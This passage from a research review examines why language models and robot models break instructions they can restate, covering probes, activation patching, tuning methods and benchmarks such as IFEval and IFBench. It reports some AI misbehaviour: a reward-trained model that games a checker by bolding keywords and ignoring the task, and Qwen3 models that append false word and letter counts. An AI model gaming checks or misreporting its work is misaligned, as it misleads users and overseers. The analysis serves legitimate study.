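The failed patch in gpt-oss-20b is also hard to interpret. Stating the requirement in words raised the model's accuracy from 77% to 94%, so it can use the information. It normally reasons before it answers, and may choose its answer well after the last token of the prompt. Consistent with this, the two answers scored nearly the same at that token before the patch. If the choice does come later, the researchers patched the wrong place, and the result doesn't show that the model fails to use the information.

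### Remedies that apply the requirement everywhere

Li and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt on ten models. They told the models to reason step by step, list the preconditions, break the goal into parts, or imagine that the obvious resource was missing. On average, accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points on the original scenarios but fell by more than 40 on the versions where the requirement didn't apply. For example, a model that lists preconditions will mention that the car has to be at the car wash, and then recommend driving there even when the user only wants to buy a voucher.

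The answers mentioned the requirement between 84% and 96% of the time, and Li and colleagues attribute at least 91% of the correct answers to these mentions. That share is almost guaranteed, because when nearly every answer contains a mention, nearly every correct answer will too, whether or not the mention helped. The program that detected mentions looked only for two words in common with a description of the requirement, so it would also have counted an answer that explained why the requirement didn't apply.

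Letting models reason for longer appeared to do even more harm. When Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning mode was on, its accuracy in cases where the requirement didn't apply fell from 60% to 4% or less, though one entry in the published table is an impossible negative value. The size of the reasoning budget, from 256 to 16,384 tokens, made almost no difference, but Claude treats any budget below 1,024 tokens as 1,024, and DeepSeek-R1 ignores the setting.

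DeepSeek-R1's results cast doubt on the whole comparison. The model reasons before every answer, with or without a budget, so it should have scored about the same in both tests. Instead, its accuracy where the requirement didn't apply fell from 76% to between 17% and 20%. Something other than reasoning must have changed between the tests, perhaps the prompt or the scoring. The same change could have inflated the harm from the four prompts, which was suspiciously similar for all of them. The safest conclusion is that telling a model to look for hidden requirements doesn't teach it to recognize when there are none. It is unclear how much this lowers accuracy.

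### Values that the model has read but doesn't report

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, used a simpler task in which the prompt contains the right answer. The prompt assigns the value "apple" to KEY1 and later "banana" to KEY2, with filler text after each. The model is then told to give KEY1's value. In a harder version, the same key receives several values, and the instruction is to give the first.

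Small models often fail at this once the filler is long. In all the settings that Karim and colleagues list, more than half of the errors were wrong values rather than answers that weren't values at all. They then took the trials in which Qwen2.5-3B had picked a wrong value and trained a probe to recover the right one. With about 50 possible values, guessing would succeed 2% of the time.

| Task | Length of each stretch of filler | Probe on the middle layer | Probe on the last layer |
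|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 tokens | 8% | 74% |
| Two keys | 512 tokens | 3% | 39% |
| First value of one key | 256 tokens | 4% | 35% |
| First value of one key | 512 tokens | 2% | 12% |

Karim and colleagues emphasise that in the easiest setting, the right value was usually present in the last layer even when the model reported another. But with 512 tokens of filler, the model got every question wrong, and the probe found the right value in only 39% or 12% of the wrong picks. In the rest, the value either never reached the end of the prompt or arrived in a form that the probe couldn't read. The evidence for a failure in the final choice therefore weakens as the task gets harder.

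*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 54 models on tasks where a key's value keeps changing and reports that the models almost never invented a value. Values absent from the prompt made up 0.9% of errors in one condition and 0.2% in the other. The models had read the values and confused their order, but we can't tell from wrong answers alone whether the right value was still available inside the model.

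Karim and colleagues also patched hidden states from successful runs into failed ones, separately for attention and for feed-forward blocks. In three model families, attention in the late layers restored the right value, while the late feed-forward blocks pushed the output away from it. Rana's measurements of forbidden words follow the same pattern. The patching result is a second, stronger reason to suspect the late feed-forward blocks, because it comes from an intervention. However, both studies used small models and tasks that require only one word.

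With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the right value every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. Using this remedy requires knowing in advance which value the question will ask for. The improvement is also weak evidence about where the original failure occurred, because a copy near the question would help whether the model had lost the value or merely preferred another. Repetition did not help Llama 3.2 3B in the hardest setting, where the model had mostly stopped answering with a value.

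### A reliable component outvoted by unreliable ones

If late attention favours the right answer and feed-forward blocks oppose it, the model's output depends on which is stronger. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied such a conflict in a task with no instruction. Seven models with up to 7 billion parameters had to close the brackets in short pieces of code. For example, the next token after "print(str(str(123" should be three closing brackets. The models were perfect with one or two brackets, but most did badly with three or four, and the GPT-2 models, of which there were four, never closed four brackets correctly.

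Rai and colleagues measured how much each attention head and each feed-forward neuron (one unit of a feed-forward block) added to the logits for the possible brackets. Most were reliable in only a narrow range of cases, and many raised the logits for right and wrong answers together. But one head in CodeLlama 7B was almost always right for every number of brackets and did better than the whole model, which averaged 96%.

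A made-up example shows how a model can do worse than one of its parts. Suppose one reliable component puts the right answer ahead of a wrong one by 3 points, and four unreliable components each put that wrong answer ahead by 1. The total is 3 − 4 = −1, so the model answers incorrectly. Doubling the reliable component's contribution gives 6 − 4 = 2, and the model answers correctly without having learned anything.

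In a very similar experiment, Rai and colleagues ranked the components by reliability and multiplied the output of the most reliable ones by between 1.1 and 2. In some models, this raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% without hurting general coding ability. The same method improved arithmetic by up to about 20 percentage points.

Their explanation is that the models have sound mechanisms, but faulty ones outweigh them. The evidence is strongest in CodeLlama, which made few mistakes to begin with. No model that scored zero had a head that was reliable for every number of brackets. In those models, a component could score 100% on the four-bracket task by always favouring four brackets. Strengthening such a component would correct the answers, but it wouldn't show that the model had internally counted the brackets correctly.

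The study shows that an instruction's failure need not have a single location. A ban on "Paris" may lower that word's logit in several places, as intended, and the model may still answer "Paris" because many other components together raise the logit by more.

### Robots that reach for the usual object

In many robots, one part of the system reads the command and another produces the movement. A vision-language-action model passes camera images and a written instruction through a backbone, which is similar to a language model that also accepts images. An action generator then turns the backbone's output into arm movements. A world action model works similarly, but also learns from predicting how the scene will change.

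Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested two models of each type in simulation. They kept a familiar scene unchanged but asked for a different object, which was visible and within reach. The robot went for the object named in the original instruction in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly requested one in at most 13%. The results were similar when two of the models controlled a real robot.

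Probes could read the requested object from the hidden states with high accuracy, which is unsurprising, since the instruction names it. The instruction also had some effect on what the robots did, especially where the scene left the task open. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, one model's success rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on a set of tasks where the same scene can call for different actions, but only from 98.2% to 64.9% on tasks where the scene makes clear what to do.

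Training may explain why an instruction loses its effect. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot model that learned from images without seeing the instructions. It completed 44.6% of the test tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that had seen them. Training does little to teach a model to use instructions when it can succeed almost as often without them.

Failures to act correctly can also start in the backbone. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked a robot's backbone 20 questions about the objects in a scene, and it answered three correctly. Where the backbone answered correctly, the robot still acted wrongly in about half of the episodes. With so few correct answers, this is weak evidence of a fault in the action generator.

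A test with a better backbone, which answered 19 of the 20 questions before robot training, is more convincing. Guo and colleagues connected this backbone to an action generator and trained the combined model on the tasks. The model then aimed for the right target 68% of the time in familiar layouts, but only 6% of the time when objects swapped places. Extra training on questions about images, meant to preserve the backbone's understanding, did not help. Clumsy grasping can't explain the drop, because they scored the robot's aim separately from its execution. They did not report whether the backbone could still answer 19 of the questions after robot training.

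### Changing what the robot does

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a robot model's activations during one task, then inserted them into its action generator while the model was processing a different scene. The arm repeated the first task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. This shows that the activations control the movement, but not how much of that control comes from the instruction, because the recorded activations also reflect the original scene.

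Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed only the instruction and patched hidden states inside the action generators of two models. The instruction influenced the predicted movements, mostly through the early layers. Both models reacted strongly when "left" became "right", but hardly at all when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene. Because they compared every prediction with the movement for the original instruction, Wulff and Cangelosi could tell that the new wording made a difference, but not whether the robot had understood it.

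The best evidence that the instruction reaches the right place but is too weak comes from Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*. They studied world action models that keep returning to a favourite object. Suppose a scene contains objects A and B, and the robot always picks B. Let *d*ₐ be the hidden state at A minus the hidden state at B when the instruction asks for A, and *d*ᵦ the same difference when it asks for B. The part that changes with the instruction is

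*I* = (*d*ₐ − *d*ᵦ) / 2

and the part that stays the same, which includes the robot's habit, is

*U* = (*d*ₐ + *d*ᵦ) / 2

If the hidden states were single numbers, with *d*ₐ = −20 and *d*ᵦ = −26, then *I* would be 3 and *U* would be −23. The instruction shifts the balance 3 points towards A, but the habit shifts it 23 points towards B, so the robot picks B whatever the user asks for.

In the real model, OpenWAM, the averages at one layer were similarly lopsided, with a length of 3.4 for *I* and 26.1 for *U*. Ji and colleagues added 32 times *I* to the hidden states at the requested object. This raised OpenWAM's success rate from 3.8% to 53.0%, and the rate at which it reached the right object from 7.0% to 80.0%. Moving the habit's signal from the usual object to the requested one raised the success rate about as much, to 50.8%.

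In both cases, the researchers told the model where the requested object was by choosing which part of the image to change. They also used a far larger dose than the lengths of *I* and *U* suggest was needed. The result shows that a strong enough instruction signal can control the robot, but it is weaker evidence that low strength was the only problem.

Training experiments support the same explanation. Ji and colleagues trained models to make the requested object's location easier to read from their hidden states, without showing them any new movements. In OpenWAM, the length of *I* rose from 3.4 to 14.1 while its direction hardly changed, and *U* shrank only slightly. OpenWAM's success rate on the full set of simulated tasks rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. They also tried this training on a real robot that had learned only to press a red button. When asked to press the green or blue one, the robot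 failed in all ten trials before the training and succeeded in all ten afterwards.

### Which locations have researchers tested by intervention?

Most of these studies combine interventions with comparisons that could reflect something else. The table separates the two.

| Where the effect may be lost | Shown by intervention | Shown only by correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words, last layers | Late attention supplies most of the suppression in successful runs | A stronger feed-forward push in failed runs |
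| Car wash, between inference and answer | A state formed after reading the requirement changes one model's answer | The model had inferred the requirement without reading it |
| Recalled values, last layers | Late attention helps and late feed-forward blocks harm | The value that a probe finds was available to the model |
| Brackets, many components | Strengthening chosen components corrects the answer | Sound mechanisms exist in the models that fail completely |
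| Robots, image regions for each object | A stronger instruction signal redirects the arm | Little attention to the instruction causes the failure |

The entries in the last column may still be right, but such evidence has been directly shown to mislead in one case. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied models that reasoned about moves in a small grid world. A probe of the hidden states could very accurately detect how decided a model was about its next move. Yet targeted edits to those states did not reliably change what the model did, whereas inserting a single suggested action into its written reasoning strongly changed its preference.

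## Why does instruction tuning leave the gap open?

Developers tune models to follow instructions despite competing tendencies, such as the late layers' push towards "Paris". This largely works, but tuned models still break instructions they can restate. There are four main explanations: tuning covers too few kinds of instruction, it instils habits of its own, it teaches models to rely less on the prompt, or it changes the models too little. To judge these explanations, it helps to know what each kind of training rewards.

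### What the training rewards

Supervised tuning uses prompts paired with example answers. It adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the answer more likely, given the prompt and the answer so far. For a prompt *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it minimises

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

A token that the model already expects adds little to this sum, and a surprising one adds more.

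Suppose the example answer to the France question is a 200-token paragraph that begins "The capital of France is the city on the Seine". The ban matters most at the token after "is", where the model would otherwise write "Paris". In our earlier example, the ban left "Paris" about 2.7 times as likely as the best alternative. If "the" is that alternative and the only other candidate, its probability is 0.27 and it adds 1.31 to the loss. If the other 199 tokens each have a probability of 0.8, together they add 44.4. The one token that depends on the ban therefore contributes about 3% of the loss.

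A training example might ask for the capital of France, forbid the word "Paris", and give the answer "It is the city on the Seine". The ban matters most at the word after "is", where the answer has "the" instead of "Paris". Later words teach the model little about the ban, because the model predicts each token from the example's own text, and "Seine" is likely after "is the city on the" whether or not the prompt forbids "Paris". Even at that first "the", the model could improve its prediction by learning to describe capitals instead of naming them, whatever the prompt says. To learn that the ban makes the difference, it also needs examples where the same question without the ban gets the answer "Paris".

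Preference training compares two answers to the same prompt. In a common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), let *r*(*y*) be the log of the answer's current probability divided by its probability before this stage of training. If answer *a* is better than answer *b*, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)])

where β is a fixed scale and σ turns any number into a probability. If both answers begin with the same words, those words cancel out, and the comparison starts at the point where one answer writes "Paris" and the other doesn't.

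Real pairs are rarely so similar. Pyatkin and colleagues took answers from five models and paired those that met every constraint with those that broke at least one. Such answers also differ in style and length, so training may reward those differences too. The pairs also came mostly from easy prompts. Of the fully correct answers, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and only 2% were to prompts with five.

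With checkable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. Pyatkin and colleagues used a method called GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model answers the France question 16 times and four of the answers avoid "Paris". The reward now depends only on the ban, with 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The four compliant answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so training makes the compliant ones more likely. But if all 16 answers contain "Paris", every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

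A program also rewards only what it checks. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words, certain keywords and six highlighted passages. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold type and never mentioned a price. This training lowered the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of overall answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3.

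### Too few kinds of instruction

A model may learn the particular constraints it practises rather than a general ability to follow constraints. If so, better training should help much more on familiar constraints than on new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu with DPO and with GRPO on the same prompts. On IFEval, GRPO scored 89.7% and DPO 79.7%. On IFBench, which uses unfamiliar constraints, GRPO scored 30.6% and DPO 29.3%, so GRPO's lead shrank from ten points to about one.

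The same happens within a single type of constraint. In one experiment, the training limits ranged from 20 to 40 sentences and the test limits from 1 to 20. Models trained on separate ranges like these did consistently worse on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the test range, and often better. The models had evidently learned something about the particular numbers as well as the rule.

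More varied training helps. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more constraint types for training, none of which appear in IFBench, and combined several in each prompt. Training on these and IFEval's own types raised Tülu's score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. On IFBench's constraints about words, one of the hardest groups, its score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%.

However, some of this gain may have come from neglecting the task. With an added reward for general answer quality, AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6 but IFBench reached only 30. The two runs used different settings, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the added reward.

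The main weakness of this explanation is that IFBench's constraints are harder as well as less familiar. One requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another requires every *n*th word to be in French. A low score could come from the same tracking problems that models have with exact word counts, and those problems would remain even if the constraints were familiar.

A second version of the test also suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the whole problem. In this version, the model was given an answer to the task and asked to rewrite it to meet the constraint. After training with checkable rewards on ordinary prompts, which give the task and constraint together, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.7% on rewriting and 45.9% on ordinary prompts, even though the constraints were equally unfamiliar in both. Rewriting may be easier because the existing answer sometimes complies already,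 but the model could apply many constraints that it failed to combine with a task. The version trained from the pretrained Qwen model scored lower on rewriting (50.0%) than on ordinary prompts (55.8%).

IFBench scores have risen since the benchmark appeared in 2025, when GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%. Models may have become better at following new constraints, but IFBench has been public for over a year, so developers may have trained on constraints like these, as they did with IFEval. Telling these explanations apart would require a fresh set of constraints of similar difficulty.

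### Habits from training

Tuning may also teach a model habits that interfere with following some instructions. Example answers are usually correct, well formatted and free of typing errors, so a model may keep writing this way even when a user asks for something else. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,012 questions in Chinese and English. In one, the model must give ten pieces of fitness advice without using separate paragraphs or a list. In another, it must answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right.

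On the English questions in *Inverse IFEval*, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, GPT-4.1 50.3% and DeepSeek-V3.1 34.4%. When instructed to give wrong answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero and o3-mini 94%. Qwen3-235B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*, which suggests that the two tests measure different things.

Habit alone doesn't explain the results. Programmers' training examples encourage comments in code, but most models scored between 65% and 86% when told to leave comments out. Perhaps users ask for this often enough that tuning covers it. The hardest category for many models was noticing a faulty question. In one example, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose their 20-day total from 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. The correct total, 1,520, isn't among the options. A good assistant would point this out, but a model that picks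 an option hasn't broken any stated instruction.

A more controlled comparison comes from Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. They gave five Qwen3.5 models familiar tasks, then changed the instruction. The models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. The failure rate counts only the questions that a model answered correctly under the usual instruction:

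failure rate = original answer given again / original answer correct

The table shows this rate as a percentage, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

| Material and changed instruction | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading test: choose a wrong option | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| Film reviews: give the opposite sentiment | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
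| Financial news: give the opposite sentiment | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| MultiArith problems: double the answer | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

In the first three rows, the smallest models nearly always did the usual task, and the largest rarely did. Larger models didn't always do better, though. On MultiArith, the 27B model solved 175 problems (97%) under the usual instruction but failed to double about 31 of those answers, a higher failure rate than the 9B model's.

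The small models' low failure rates on arithmetic don't show that they followed the instruction, because a model that gave neither the original answer nor its double did not count as failing. The 2B model also solved only about 6% of the MultiArith problems to begin with, so its rate is based on about 11 problems.

Wording made a large difference for models of intermediate size. The published average and spread imply that the 9B model's failure rate on financial news was below 7% with one wording and above 84% with another. The model could reverse the label, but whether it did depended on the wording. Farajidizaji and Raina didn't check whether the models understood the wordings that failed, so the cause could be poor comprehension as much as a habit overriding the request. They also had the models answer without reasoning first.

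Neither study tested pretrained models, and pretraining could have created the same habits, since questions in ordinary text usually come with correct answers. Pyatkin and colleagues made a partial comparison by applying checkable rewards to both pretrained and instruction-tuned models.

| Model family | IFEval, from pretrained | IFEval, from tuned | IFBench, from pretrained | IFBench, from tuned |
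|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Tülu 3 when tuned) | 88.2 | 92.2 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

Earlier tuning helped with familiar constraints and hurt with unfamiliar ones, as we would expect if it had left habits that were hard to override. But the pretrained models also learned to reason before answering, which may explain their lead on IFBench. They also had little general ability to lose. The Qwen model trained this way scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval, so it may have met the constraints partly by focusing less on the task.

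### Learning to rely less on the prompt

If a model can already answer a training question from memory, it can produce the example answer without using the information in the prompt. Enough such examples might teach it to give the prompt less weight. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect by comparing the pretrained and tuned versions of eight open models. They hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked for the information in that sentence.

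Most of the models made more errors after tuning. Much of this increase disappeared when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's reply. Llama 2 13B found 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. Tuning had therefore left the model's ability to find the sentence largely intact, but the model used it less when the template marked the text as the user's.

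With the template, the models also gave less attention to the user's text and more to their own replies. Increasing attention to the user's text in Llama 2 13B raised its score to 93.8%, recovering just under half of the drop. This suggests that low attention caused some of the errors. But it can't be sufficient to cause them, because Llama 3 and Gemma 2 showed the same shift in attention and still found the hidden sentence every time in texts of the length used to measure the shift.

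Wang and colleagues then estimated how many training examples depend on the prompt by measuring how much attention a tuned model gave to the user's text. At their chosen cut-off, the share was 10%, 18% and 23% in three datasets. They marked these examples with a special token during tuning and added the same token to every test prompt. In the most extreme case, Llama 2 7B's score at finding hidden sentences rose from 34% to 70%, but its rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. Most other models changed less, and several improved on both measures.

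Goyal and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical account, which they call context-parametric inversion. According to *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), they proved that examples which don't depend on the prompt's information eventually dominate the training updates. This may be because a question that the model can answer only from the prompt produces a large loss at first, and so strongly influences training. Once the model has learned to use the prompt, that loss shrinks. The remaining updates come increasingly from answers the model could give from memory, which can teach it to rely more on memory and less on the prompt.

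The France question seems to fit this pattern, since the model can answer it from the question alone. But these experiments concern how models use information in the prompt, such as a passage that contradicts what they remember. Following an instruction is a different skill, which tuning clearly improves. Training a model to rely on supplied text can even make it worse at following instructions. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), training Vicuna 7B on tasks that depended on supplied text made it more faithful to that text but reduced its instruction-following score by 37.9%.

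Later work suggests that the problem lies in the choice of training examples. *Precise Information Control* tuned a model on answers that had to stick strictly to the claims in the prompt, and the model kept its reliance on the prompt. Preference training strengthened that reliance. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses examples in which the prompt contradicts the model's memory. Goyal and colleagues had found that such examples shift reliance back towards the prompt. For bans, the equivalent would be many prompts that forbid the answer the model is most likely to give, such as "Paris".

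### Does tuning only change the surface?

Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023), after they turned a pretrained model into a good assistant with only 1,000 examples. The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If this is right, tuning may do little to change the pretrained tendencies that cause many failures.

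Critics objected that "knowledge" and "superficial" were too vague, and that performance on many tasks keeps improving well beyond a few examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, responded with a measurable version. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score δ with the help of a model θ:

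*C*(task at δ | θ) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P* using θ) ≥ δ }

The program might contain a prompt, training examples or small changes to the model's parameters. The hypothesis is that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

Olmo 3 7B's best score on IFEval was 26.6% when starting from random parameters and 68.5% when starting from the pretrained model. The 68.5% score took a program of about 25 million bits (3 megabytes), which is tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining. With the fully tuned model, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte) barely improved the score. Tuning had made good performance much easier to reach, but performance was still not perfect.

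These lengths are upper limits, since there may be shorter programs that nobody has found. Olmo's later training also included data for IFEval, so the tuned model had been prepared for the test. And Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately set no maximum program length for a change to count as superficial, which makes the hypothesis easier to study but harder to refute.

A change that takes little information to describe can still have a large effect on behaviour, as the few bytes in "answer in JSON" can. The result supports the idea that pretraining supplies most of the ability to follow instructions, as does Stolfo and colleagues' finding that steering vectors from tuned models work in pretrained ones. But the result doesn't explain why a tuned model uses that ability for one instruction and not for another.

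A study of very simple instructions gives more direct evidence that tuning leaves old tendencies in place. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 tuned models multiple-choice questions and told them to reply with only the label of the right option. They kept the questions the same but changed the labels between numbers, letters and Roman numerals. The table gives averages for MMLU, a general knowledge test, and for the harder MMLU-Pro.

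| Labels | Correct answers on MMLU | Replies with a permitted label on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 63.1% | 98.8% |
| Letters | 42.2% | 51.2% |
| Roman numerals | 32.6% | 44.1% |

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 80.6% with numbers and 8.4% with Roman numerals. It must have been able to answer many of the questions that it failed to answer in the required form. Adding three worked examples to the prompt brought no statistically significant improvement.

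Some of these failures are less basic than they look, because a reply counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly. "B. Kidney" would fail even though it identifies the right option. Two Phi-3 models scored about 64% with numbers and essentially zero with letters, which looks more like a fixed reply format than an inability to use letters. Still, many models replied with a number when told to use a letter or a Roman numeral. When Lim and Lim also accepted numbers, 13 models gave acceptable replies over 80% of the time, up from 7.

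They also compared five of the tuned models with their pretrained versions, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the difference between label styles in only five. The difference shrank by about 26 points in Qwen's 14B model but grew in its 1.5B model. The preference for certain labels therefore seems to come at least partly from pretraining, and tuning doesn't reliably remove it. All the models ran at reduced numerical precision to save memory, which may have made them less reliable than the full versions.

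### Would more tuning close the gap?

The explanations make different predictions about further training.

| Explanation | Would more of the same tuning help? | What should help more? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of instruction | Yes, mostly for the kinds it includes | A wider range of constraints and values |
| Habits from training | No, it would reinforce them | Examples that require breaking the habit |
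| Less reliance on the prompt | No, it could make this worse | Examples that memory alone would get wrong |
| Surface change | Only until it has brought out what pretraining taught | Better pretraining, or training that builds new skills |

The gains from varied constraints favour the first explanation and count against a strong form of the last one. Tülu's large gain on constraints about words came from tuning alone. GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes produces, so a defender of the hypothesis could reply that the model already had the skill. But if tuning can bring out that much unused skill, calling its effect superficial doesn't help us predict when it will stop working.

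In the Qwen3.5 family, the failure to follow a changed instruction nearly disappeared on several tasks as models grew from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The models have similar tuning recipes, so size probably accounts for much of the improvement. It is harder to tell why size helps. Larger models may represent the unusual request more clearly, or they may learn more general lessons from the same examples.

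Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This evidence concerns character training, not instructions about format or wording, but it resembles what happens when a model learns IFEval's constraints without learning to follow new ones.

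Other training has generalised better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to design training against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark kept out of training, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Each problem already had public tests that the agents could train against. Obedience to a ban on a word is at least as easy to test, so it may respond to training more as these problems did than as a broad character trait would.

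## Does reasoning before answering close the gap?

Many models now write a reasoning trace before they answer, where they can restate the instruction, try out an answer and check it. Programs that score compliance usually remove the trace first, so a forbidden word in the trace doesn't count as a violation.

In our example, "Paris" still leads by one point despite the ban. Suppose the model first writes "I can't use the name, so I'll say the city on the Seine". When it begins its answer, it can copy a compliant phrase from a few tokens back. If having that phrase nearby raises the logit for its first word by two points, that word leads "Paris" by one. This may be why reasoning nearly eliminated forbidden words from gpt-oss-20b's descriptions in the Taboo study.

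Reasoning can also make an instruction harder to follow, because it puts more text between the instruction and the answer and may repeat a word the instruction forbids many times. A plan the model writes while reasoning is only more text in the prompt, so the model can fail to follow it just as it can fail to follow the instruction.

### Which constraints improve and which get worse

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on IFEval, using the same prompts with built-in reasoning switched on and then off. Reasoning lowered the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint in all five models, by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. These net declines were small because larger changes in both directions partly cancelled out. In Qwen3-14B, reasoning turned 4.8% of prompts from failures into successes and 5.4%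 from successes into failures.

Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 constraint types into three groups. The table gives the change in pass rate with reasoning, in percentage points.

| Group | Examples | Qwen3 | Qwen3, answers of similar length | Hunyuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Word counts, letter counts, number of placeholders | +5.3 | +3.6 to +4.7 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision | No commas, all capitals, a fixed closing sentence | −8.5 | −1.6 to −2.3 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
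| Neutral | Forbidden words, JSON, number of bullet points | +0.6 | 0.0 to +1.9 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints after seeing which ones improved or got worse in the Qwen3 models, so the Qwen3 column can't confirm the grouping. Four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, which weren't used to create the groups, provide better evidence. They show the same split, even though reasoning raised the overall score in three of them and left the fourth unchanged.

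Word bans are in the neutral group, where reasoning helped some sizes of Qwen3 and hurt others, so the large gain in the Taboo study doesn't extend to every model and task. A Taboo description is also short enough for a model to draft in full before it answers.

Longer answers give a model more chances to use a forbidden comma, and reasoning made answers longer on average. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss on precision constraints shrinks to about two points. But a failure can also change the length, because one constraint in this group requires the model to repeat the request before answering it, and an answer that leaves out the repetition is shorter. Comparing only answers of similar length would remove some of these failures, so the comparison may overstate how much of the loss comes from length.

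### Traces that contain the rule

Senthil Kumar gives two examples of an "execution gap", in which the reasoning trace contains the rule but the answer breaks it. Qwen3-1.7B was asked for two poems totaling at least 300 words and planned 150 words for each. It wrote 247 words and added "Word count: 300" at the end. Qwen3-4B was asked to write a staff evaluation form using the letter "i" fewer than six times. Its answer used the letter 69 times but ended with a stated count of five.

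The poems fit the description, since the plan would have worked if the model had kept count. Claude 4.7 Opus's palindrome of word counts failed in a similar way. The evaluation form differs because the plan was already wrong. While checking its list of headings and criteria, the model wrote that "Reliability" and "Punctuality" contain no "i". It understood the rule but couldn't apply it to the words it had chosen. These examples don't show how common either problem is.

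Senthil Kumar used a model trained for web search to score how closely each trace matched the constraint. For planning constraints, this score had almost no correlation with success (0.02). The 39 cases that reasoning turned from success into failure had the highest average score, 2.82, compared with 1.28 for the 73 that it turned from failure into success. The traces therefore discussed the constraint in many failures. But a search model can't tell a sound plan from a bad one, so we would expect a low correlation if many of the plans were wrong. The reasoning model may also write more about constraints that it has trouble following.

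Senthil Kumar also used activation patching to try to reverse the changes between the two modes, copying activations at the prompt's tokens from the run that passed into the run that failed. This restored compliance in 32% to 58% of the precision cases and 14% to 40% of the planning cases, depending on the model. Senthil Kumar takes the lower rates for planning as a sign that it depends more on the trace. However, the two prompts are identical until the model's reply begins, where the version without reasoning adds an empty trace. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the copied activations should have been the same as the ones they replaced. The restored answers probably have another cause, such as rounding differences that changed the output when two tokens were almost equally likely.

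### The right calculation and the wrong button

A test of whether models follow a correct plan should use a task in which following it is easy. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used a bandit task, a game in which each of several buttons pays random rewards around its own unknown average. The player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A standard rule, called the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button the score

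average reward + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

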